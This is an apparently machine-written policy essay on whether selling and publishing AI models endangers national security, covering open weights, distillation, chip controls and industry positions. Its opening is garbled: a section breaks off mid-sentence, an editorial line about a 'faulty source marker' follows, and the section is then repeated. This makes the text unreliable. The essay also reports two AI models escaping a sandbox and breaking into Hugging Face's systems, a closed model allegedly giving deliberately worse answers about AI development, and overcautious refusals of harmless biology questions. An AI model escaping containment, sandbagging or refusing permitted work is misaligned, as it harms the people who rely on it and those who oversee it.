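# Is the spread of AI capabilities through a free market a national security risk in itself?

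## What it means for AI capability to spread through a market

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability, such as finding flaws in software, from the developer that first achieved it to many other people and organizations. In artificial intelligence, much of this spread happens through commerce. Companies sell access to their models to customers around the world, and some publish models that anyone can download and keep. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether this trade endangers national security in itself, even when every sale is lawful and no single buyer looks dangerous.

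The disagreement became a public quarrel in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a downloadable model that came close to the best American systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces to that release an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. More than two hundred organizations, among them Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The developer of the Claude models, Anthropic, did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that he had never sought a ban. He did fear that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than the United States has, and that attackers would use powerful models for cyber and biological attacks. In June *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI, had already called *Red Lines* (2026)|

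The draft above broke off at a faulty source marker. The complete section follows and replaces it.

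## What it means for AI capability to spread through a market

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability, such as finding flaws in software, from the developer that first achieved it to many others. In artificial intelligence, much of this spread happens through commerce. Companies sell access to their models to customers around the world, and some publish models that anyone can download and keep. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether this trade endangers national security in itself, meaning even when every sale is lawful and no single buyer looks dangerous.

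The disagreement became a public quarrel in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a downloadable model that came close to the best American systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the release prompted an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the US government not to restrict such models. More than two hundred organizations signed it, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that he had never sought a ban, but he feared that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than the United States has and that attackers would use powerful models for cyber and biological attacks. *Red Lines* (2026), a report published in June 2026, had already described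 Chinese AI systems as a growing threat to American security.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), observes that general-purpose inventions have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer was first used for commercial navigation, then helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine also extended Europe's military reach. The United States has tried to act early on AI by restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though inconsistently.

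### Models, weights and compute

A model is a program whose behavior comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model interprets its input and generates its output, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers to run them can use the model.

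Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, which in practice means specialized chips in data centers. Much of the argument over controls is based on the fact that chips are physical, expensive and scarce, while a model's weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

### Five routes to a new holder

Most people use a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, by paying for access to it. Such a model is usually closed, which means the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through a service the developer controls. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can screen requests and close accounts. All customers can also lose access at once. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that when the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, both models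 went down worldwide for 18 days.

Monitoring is limited because a seller can read every prompt without knowing who sent it. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that reached its models through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

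Publishing a model hands over far more. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it on private machines, where no supplier can watch or cut off the service. (Open-source models, in the stricter sense that Brookings uses, also come with their training data and code.) Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall such a model and that users can get around its safeguards by fine-tuning, a further round of training. The letter's signatories concede the point about control and add, in Microsoft's text, that modified versions are hard to trace. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

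Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This costs less than reaching the same level from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. The student acquires only selected skills from the teacher, and its developer still needs advanced chips.

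The owner of the teacher model can sometimes detect distillation while it is happening. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But banning an account does not take back the answers already collected. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. A US official called it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations considered it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

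Chips are more general, because buyers can use them to train or run any model, including one they obtained another way. After delivery, the seller can't routinely see what the chips compute. Renting chips out leaves the owner with more control, since the owner keeps the hardware and can end the contract. But rental has also let Chinese companies use Nvidia processors in other countries without importing them, a gap that BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, set out to close in November. Losing rented chips slows a company's future work but doesn't affect its finished models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost its overseas computing power.

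The remaining way for capability to spread is theft. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open model's, and the developer can't monitor how the model is used or take it back. RAND, a policy research institute, wrote in 2024 that this would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse a company's most valuable work. Its report, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes, identifies 38 ways to attack and defines five levels of security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level three, which stops criminals but not skilled hackers working for a state. Anthropic objected that the assessors had no access to its internal systems, but it had stated in its own August risk report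 that its safeguards don't cover the most sophisticated state attacks.

Thieves can take know-how too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to convey some of it. Theft matters here because commercial developers hold the weights and largely choose how much to spend on guarding them. It is not a market transaction, though, and a ban on sales would not end it.

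Kimi K3 shows how these routes can combine. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, American security agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 US models, including Fable 5, to train K3 and an earlier model. Moonshot also uses computing power overseas, and it published K3's weights. If the allegation is right, abilities that Anthropic had sold under supervision became partly available without supervision, and without anyone breaking into a server.

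### What counts as a free market

A free market here means one in which developers and buyers decide what to sell and publish without first getting a government's permission. No major AI power now has a pure one. Since 2023, China's internet regulator has required companies to register generative models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. In June 2026, US President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their release, and the German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

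Governments restrict some ways of spreading AI capability more than others. American chip exporters need licenses for many destinations, while developers can publish model weights much more freely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce a 2025 control on certain model weights, then formally withdrew it. The practical question is therefore how much danger comes from the transactions that governments still do not restrict.

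### Three readings of "in itself"

People who call the spread of AI capabilities a risk in itself may mean different things, and evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

On a categorical reading, the spread of AI capability does harm no matter who receives it, even if no buyer is hostile. Neil Thompson, whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, suggested that if AI produced scientific and engineering discoveries very quickly and all over the world, this alone would cause serious disruption and change the balance of power. Supporting this reading would require evidence that careful and friendly holders cause harm, and that added access does not make other holders safer.

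In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still held the models and no hostile buyer was involved, so the incident is evidence that the capability is dangerous but weak evidence about the effects of its spread. Hugging Face then tried to investigate with closed models, but their guardrails blocked much of the work. As Brookings recounts, it made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Wider access helped a defender in this case, which refutes the claim that every transfer does harm but doesn't show whether transfers do more harm than good overall.

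The argument that individually harmless transfers may add up to a harmful total is harder to dismiss. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, and each sale's share of it may be too small for the buyer or seller to notice. Distillation is a good example. Anthropic describes a prompt asking for help from an expert data analyst, which looks ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. American officials have applied similar reasoning to chips. Under the November rule that Morrison Foerster describes, the license requirement depends on whether a data center, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese and certain other foreign companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined computing capacity.

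There is some sign that recipients slow down when the total transferred shrinks. The Business Times, citing one anonymous source, reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its GLM-5.5 model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. In the same week, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match systems around three times its size, as one would expect if engineering also matters a good deal. It also matters whether capabilities improve gradually with resources or jump, a distinction Pruet and colleagues make. If they improve gradually, governments could watch the total rise and respond. If they jump, a transfer no larger than earlier ones might carry a recipient over the threshold.

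On a conditional reading, spread is harmful only in certain circumstances. The most important factor is the offense-defense balance, which is whether a technology makes attack or defense easier relative to the effort each side puts in. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argue that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while defending against it takes years. Both could be right, the signatories about software and Amodei about disease, so each field needs its own tests of what people can do with a model that they could not do without it.

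Another condition is adoption capacity, meaning the money, skills and organization that turn a technology into usable power. Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut."

Anyone who holds the conditional view should say that spread is not a risk in itself, but it could still be dangerous in practice if the conditions that make it so turn out to be common and lasting. Who holds a model also matters. Amodei's gravest concern is a model that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Nobody would sell or publish such a model. Whether the market is partly responsible for it depends on how far the state could have got without buying chips and training on other models' answers.

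## The case that open sale and release is a security risk

People who want limits on the sale and release of powerful models can make their case without accusing anyone of bad faith. A seller compares the price with its costs, and a buyer compares the price with what the product is worth to them. If the sale also makes an attack on strangers slightly more likely, or a rival army slightly stronger, neither has a financial reason to take that into account. Economists expect a market to supply too much of a product when some of the harm from it falls on outsiders.

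### Costs that fall outside the sale

In a hypothetical case, a company would gain $40 million from publishing a model, mostly through extra cloud business, and the model's users would gain $60 million. Publication would also add a 1% chance of an attack that costs $20 billion. The expected cost of that attack is $200 million, twice the combined gain. But the company has a financial reason to hold back only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the damage, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

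If the added chance of an attack is 0.25% instead, the expected cost is $50 million and publication does more good than harm. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, so the example supports only the conclusion that a company's profit is a poor guide to whether it should publish.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses the same idea as a formula. A developer maximizes its profit minus χ times the expected harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. Open release can be "privately excessive" when it undercuts a competitor's product or sets a technical standard while other people bear the harm from misuse. But a company that sells subscriptions to a closed model may also restrict access more than the public interest requires, because it loses nothing when outside security researchers have to work without the model.

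Competition discourages AI companies from holding back releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a company may profit from the same release that makes malicious use possible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 surveyed experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks of AI, and considered users and the general public most exposed to them. On average, they estimated a more than 10% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. That estimate includes weapons that states build for themselves, so it doesn't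 isolate the effect of open sale.

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, make the military argument more exact by studying goods with both civilian and military uses. In their illustration, about 20 cents of every dollar of American chip exports to China goes to the Chinese military, and about 10 cents comes back to American buyers inside electronics. An export tax raises the price for both the Chinese military and those American buyers. The best tax is therefore higher when military tension is high, and lower when China can easily replace American chips with its own. If a government would want a high tax but can't set one, a ban is the second-best choice. Replacements matter for AI models too, since withholding one of several similar models achieves little.

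The Daily Economy's *Trade Does Not Create A National Security Externality* objects to this approach. It argues that if the government exists only to protect its citizens, the costs of security are the citizens' own. They can decide democratically how much security they want, and compare trade limits with other remedies such as tax-funded defense. This is a good reason not to assume that restricting trade is the best remedy. But it gives a company deciding whether to publish a model no reason to consider the harm to others, unless voters have already changed the law.

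Even if developers cared about everyone's losses, too many dangerous models might still come out, because publication needs only one developer to misjudge the risk. If five developers could each publish the same dangerous model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would publish it is 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that even purely altruistic people act too often in such situations if each relies on their own judgment. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that the result holds only if people reason badly. A careful developer would realize that its own choice matters only if all the others have held back, and would treat their restraint as a warning. In a market, however, the developer could also gain business by releasing a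 model that its competitors have withheld.

### Small risks and many holders

Suppose that N people or organizations hold a dangerous capability, and each independently has the same probability p of using it catastrophically during some period. The chance that none of them does is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1−(1−p)^N. The table uses an illustrative p of 1 in 100,000, which is not an estimate of any real risk.

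| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Same average p, but a 90% chance that the model is useless for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the same formula over time to estimate how long civilizations survive. If there are E holders and each has an annual probability P of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for y years is (1−P)^(Ey). Ten thousand holders over ten years therefore pose the same risk as 100,000 holders over one year. The median wait for the first catastrophe is about 0.7/(E×P) years, or seven years for 10,000 holders who each have an annual probability of 1 in 100,000.

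Real holders are not independent, because they share the same model. If it can't help with the attack, it can't help any of them. The last column of the table shows the risk if there is a 90% chance that the model can't help and a 10% chance that it can, in which case each holder's probability is 1 in 10,000. The average probability per holder is still 1 in 100,000, but the overall risk can't exceed 10%, however many holders there are. Other connections between holders raise the risk. A war could make many of them more willing to attack, and one successful attacker could inspire others.

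Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. Sotos observes that unequal risks around the same average raise the overall risk. This is true when independent holders differ from one another, but uncertainty about something they all share, such as the model's usefulness, lowers it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows how much one holder can matter. With 2,755 holders who each pose a one-in-a-million risk per year, the median wait is 251 years. If one of them poses a 15% risk per year instead, the median wait falls to 4.2 years. Removing all the others would lengthen it only to about 4.3 years.

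So who holds a capability matters much more than how many hold it. A seller that could identify and refuse the one dangerous customer would do far more good than one that halved its customer list at random. This is a stronger argument against publishing models than against selling access to them, because only a seller can screen customers, even if imperfectly.

Having a model is also different from being able to carry out an attack. Sotos counts only holders with the "full stack" of abilities, who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. Download counts can likewise overstate how many people could carry out an attack. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips) to run Kimi K3. If only one in a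 hundred of 100,000 downloaders could act, the 63% in the table would fall to 1%.

A decision to sell or release a model should depend on the risk this adds, not the total risk that the formula gives. In Commey's analysis, the added risk depends on how soon each group of attackers would get a comparable model another way. With Commey's illustrative rates, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so a release adds only the remaining 39% of the capability they would gain. For casual attackers with no other source, a release adds nearly all of that capability. Restriction therefore works best against people who can't steal, distill or train a model themselves, and worst against powerful states. Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model closed was best in 18% of all combinations, and in 38% of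 those with the most damaging casual misuse. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions.

A release that helps defenders could lower every holder's chance of a successful attack. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) doubt that this would happen in software if both sides got the same AI at once. An attacker has to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, and strike, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. In their model, simultaneous release gives the defender no head start and can even make things worse, but giving the AI to the defender first helps. Anthropic's Project Glasswing takes this approach by giving vetted organizations early use of its cyber models, according to The Next Web. Landolt and colleagues' result depends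 on their assumption that the defender's path is longer, and it supports a delay before public release more than a permanent restriction.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei made a national security case with a different emphasis in a statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026, days after the industry letter on open models. He fears most that authoritarian governments, above all China's, could use stronger models to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. His lesser fear is misuse by attackers, to which he added serious alignment problems, meaning that models act against their developers' intentions.

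Amodei called the openness of a rival's model "irrelevant" to the fear of authoritarian dominance. An army benefits from having a strong model, whether or not anyone else can download it. Publishing the model might even reduce the army's advantage, since its opponents could use it too. On this view, the risk depends on whether the state can obtain such a model at all, so Amodei concentrates on what goes into building one.

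He proposed three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and workarounds. Amodei's reasoning is that models improve with the computing power that developers use to train them, and that China can't make enough chips itself to overtake the United States.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation. It saves chips, and so partly evades the limits on their sale. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not level with them.
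- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks.

The testing requirement addresses misuse directly. Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, but he wants to settle this case by case through testing. Testing would have to be worldwide to work, and he thinks China could cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

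Banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little about either fear. The Chinese army would keep its models, and would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei also described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good".

His argument about chips depends on China's production staying limited. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), technology adviser Eric Miller contends that the American controls of 2022 led Beijing to spend billions of dollars on its own chip industry and create a stronger competitor. If that industry catches up, the argument for withholding chips is much weaker, though a delay of several years could still be valuable.

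Mandatory testing may also differ less from a ban than it first appears. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If a closed model failed a test, its developer could still release it later with better monitoring or to a narrower group of customers. Developers can't impose these restrictions on an open model after publication, so blocking its release amounts to a ban on that model. Amodei can consistently oppose a ban on all open models, but the practical difference depends on how many of them would fail.

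In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya also argues that because Anthropic sells models to the American government, including for defense, its objection is to the wrong state having the capability. The firm writes that this is "not a safety argument", though it may be sound American policy. The criticism is fair. Amodei's greater fear is therefore one of the conditional arguments, since it depends on who has AI. He thinks that certain governments would do great harm with it, and that the chip market and the sale of access to closed models are helping them to get it.

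### Nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that publicly releasing a model capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely to use biological weapons than superpowers are. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

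Hendrycks and colleagues argue that major powers can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. But they consider terrorist groups and small outlaw states harder to predict and deter, so they want to limit what these actors can do, as governments already try to with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They call this part of their strategy nonproliferation, and it covers chips, model weights and the use of finished models.

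Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations, and software built into a chip could disable it if it were moved to an unauthorized country. Companies would also protect their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't ask for protection against the best state hackers, because this could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies rely on.

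For models on sale, they propose safeguards, government tests of those safeguards, and identity checks on customers, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. They prefer making developers legally liable to licensing them, and a developer would be presumed partly responsible when misuse of its model did great harm. Liability raises what Commey calls χ, the developer's own share of the harm, and so directly reduces the externality. It can't remove the externality completely, because no company can pay for damage greater than everything it owns.

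Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can recall published weights and attackers often have the advantage. Like Amodei, they expect defenses against a new pathogen to lag behind the attack. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because the systems must keep running or the supplier no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. They would let technology spread widely if it favors defenders, and limit it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favors attackers but the harm would stay local, they consider the choice debatable.

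The comparison with uranium works better for training models than for using them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This helps explain why a terrorist group couldn't train a frontier model, but the group would need far fewer chips to run one published by someone else. Limits on chips therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Only the agreement on weights could, and a single capable developer outside the agreement could undermine it by publishing a model.

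No open model has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. Özcan and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of safety, because developers keep releasing more capable models and one may cross a dangerous threshold without anyone noticing until after its release. This record is some evidence about the models people already have, but weak evidence about more capable ones.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

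Critics of Amodei think his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Miller warns of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. He thinks only rich companies could afford independent testing, and a ten-person start-up couldn't employ enough people to handle complicated rules. Limits on open models would also push business customers toward paid services like Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has raised the same concern. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated it in August, after Amodei's statement.

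Anthropic has a lot to lose from open release. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. Its customers pay premium prices, and they have less reason to do so if they can download a nearly equal model for free.

Amodei agrees that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The tests he supports would apply to both open and closed models, and he welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption largely answers Miller's point about the ten-person start-up. But a mid-sized company that publishes a highly capable model would still have to pay for the tests, and might lose its whole product if the model failed.

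Financial interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong. Supporters of open models have financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips that run these models, and Commey notes that a platform company gains when its model becomes a standard. A company's business also doesn't always determine its position. OpenAI sells closed models and had expressed concerns similar to Anthropic's, yet it signed the industry letter.

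Amodei's measures also differ in how far they serve Anthropic's profits as well as security. Testing would cost both Anthropic and its rivals money. Chip limits would slow its Chinese competitors but not protect it from American ones. Action against distillation serves its business most directly, because every successful distillation campaign can produce a cheaper substitute for Claude. Mishcon de Reya adds that AI companies, which have faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books, have not properly explained why others shouldn't train on their models' answers. However, this complaint about inconsistency has no bearing on how much a distilled model would help a hostile army.

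## The case that broad access serves the public

The industry letter of July 24, 2026 became widely known when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. It had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Constantin noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google soon signed, and by August the copy on Microsoft's website listed about 270 signatories, now including Amazon and SpaceX.

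The signatories want Americans to judge the country's AI leadership by how widely AI spreads through the economy, not by one frontier model. They argue that open-weight models lower costs, spread the gains, free customers from dependence on a single supplier, and let more people find and fix flaws. They admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response to this risk, but they don't try to show that the risk is small. They ask the government for cheaper computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and narrow legal action against unlawful distillation.

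Other signatories besides Nvidia, whose chips run open models, would profit from what the letter asks for. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out that Meta and Mistral publish open models, and that the venture capital firms that signed fund start-ups that can't afford frontier prices. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computers that run open models. Sellers of closed models also have a lot of money at stake. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models took about 96% of the revenue on one large marketplace.

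### Lower prices and more users

The economic argument starts with competition between hosts, the companies that run models for paying customers. A closed model's developer decides who may sell access to it, while anyone with enough chips can offer an open model if they meet any conditions in its license. Kimi K3's license, for example, requires companies that earn large sums by reselling the model to sign a separate agreement. Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. Sixteen companies there offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, but only OpenAI and Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-5.

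In the summer of 2025, open models on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens (pieces of text roughly as long as a word), compared with $1.86 for closed models. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much more customers could save. For each week from June to August 2025, they identified closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, outscored GPT-4.1 on science and coding at about a tenth of the price. They multiplied each such closed model's usage by the price difference, and the total came to about 71% of all spending on OpenRouter, which handles only about 1% of the market. If the rest of the market followed the same pattern, customers could save $24.8 billion of the $35.1 billion they spend each year.

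The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* presents the result as billions of dollars in possible savings. Nagle is affiliated with the foundation, which signed the letter. The figure is what customers could have saved by switching to open models, which they chose not to do. They may have had good reasons, such as reliability, trust or the trouble of changing systems, but the data can't show why they stayed.

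Users' actual savings from open models were far smaller. Without open models, these users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more per year for the cheapest closed models of equal quality. This range is a better guide to what a ban would have cost in 2025, but it is probably too low because it leaves out customized models, models run on private computers, and any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones. Open models' share of use has also grown since then. Tom Tunguz, a venture investor, put it at 69% of classified OpenRouter traffic in June 2026, compared with about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data.

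Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar price gap in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured ability. They also found that most demand is for models well below the frontier. Programmers want models close to the frontier, while people who need translation or role-play choose much weaker ones. (Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon.) *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that open models offer the best value at low and middle prices, but that closed models make the fewest errors.

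It is less clear how many new users lower prices attract. *State of AI* (2026) found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared different hosts of the same model from day to day and found a much stronger response, slightly more than 1% extra use for each 1% price cut, but some of that increase probably came from customers switching hosts. Both datasets cover people who already pay for AI, so neither shows how many schools or clinics would start using it if it cost less.

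Some uses depend on running a model locally. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait for an answer from a distant data center or rely on a constant connection. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) doubts that a $200-a-month subscription could ever protect billions of devices, and thinks free local models may be the only affordable way to do it.

There is little evidence on how open models affect the whole economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of their wider effects and turned to related cases, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical open release and fell around closed ones. Investors may have expected faster growth from open models, but a change this small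 has many possible causes.

Cheap copies could also discourage companies from paying to develop the next frontier model. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for the frontier if it is worth the price, and that Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of profitable businesses in phones and cloud computing. This is persuasive when open developers pay for their own research, but less so for distillation. A company may never earn back the cost of a model whose answers are used to train a free rival, however much customers value the original. People who worry mainly about dangerous capabilities might even welcome slower investment.

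Most of these economic benefits would remain if governments held back only the most dangerous models, since most customers don't need the most capable ones. But customers do need models with open weights, because competition between the companies that host them makes them so cheap.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A hospital or ministry that builds its work around one closed model depends on one company's servers, prices and rules. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work.

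The letter's signatories call a few closed models "single points of failure" because one breakdown or break-in could affect many customers at once. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that the leading developers borrow far more than they earn, so a loss of investor confidence could interrupt their services or put the companies under new owners.

Concentration also gives suppliers power over their customers. James Marks, a retired general who commanded the US Army Intelligence Center, objects in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that the developer of a closed model can change the model, its rules or its availability overnight. He cites reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology, and researchers' accusations that it deliberately gave worse answers about AI development. The second complaint, if true, is more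 serious because a supplier could use such a restriction to hold back its competitors.

Spending on AI models is concentrated, but the leaders change. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic took in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, nearly two-thirds of what the leading closed-model companies earned there. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point that year, and that the top model usually kept its place for only a few months. Lasting control by one company therefore looks less likely than critics fear, though customers who can't easily switch gain little from this competition.

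The market for open models may be concentrating too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face between 2020 and August 2025. The share of Google, Meta and OpenAI fell sharply, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen grew enough that they might come to dominate. Still, someone who has downloaded a Qwen model can keep using it without Alibaba's permission, though Alibaba controls the next version.

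Governments are customers as well. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025. The American government can run them on classified networks with no outside connection, and it doesn't have to negotiate a usage policy with OpenAI. Anthropic responded to the same pressures by enforcing its usage policy and going to court.

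Supporters of open models see them as protection for elected governments against private companies. But open models also remove a check on those governments. A supplier can refuse to take part in mass surveillance, but it can't stop a government from using a model it has already downloaded. Citizens can download the same models, but they don't have a government's computers or data. Open weights therefore limit the power of companies more than the power of states.

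A customer could guard against breakdowns by signing a contract with a second closed supplier. But to bargain with a powerful supplier, it needs an alternative it could really switch to, and open weights provide one only if they are nearly as good for the customer's work. A policy that held back the strongest open models would therefore weaken the bargaining power of demanding customers, such as software companies, but would have little effect on customers with simpler needs.

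### Access that no foreign government can withdraw

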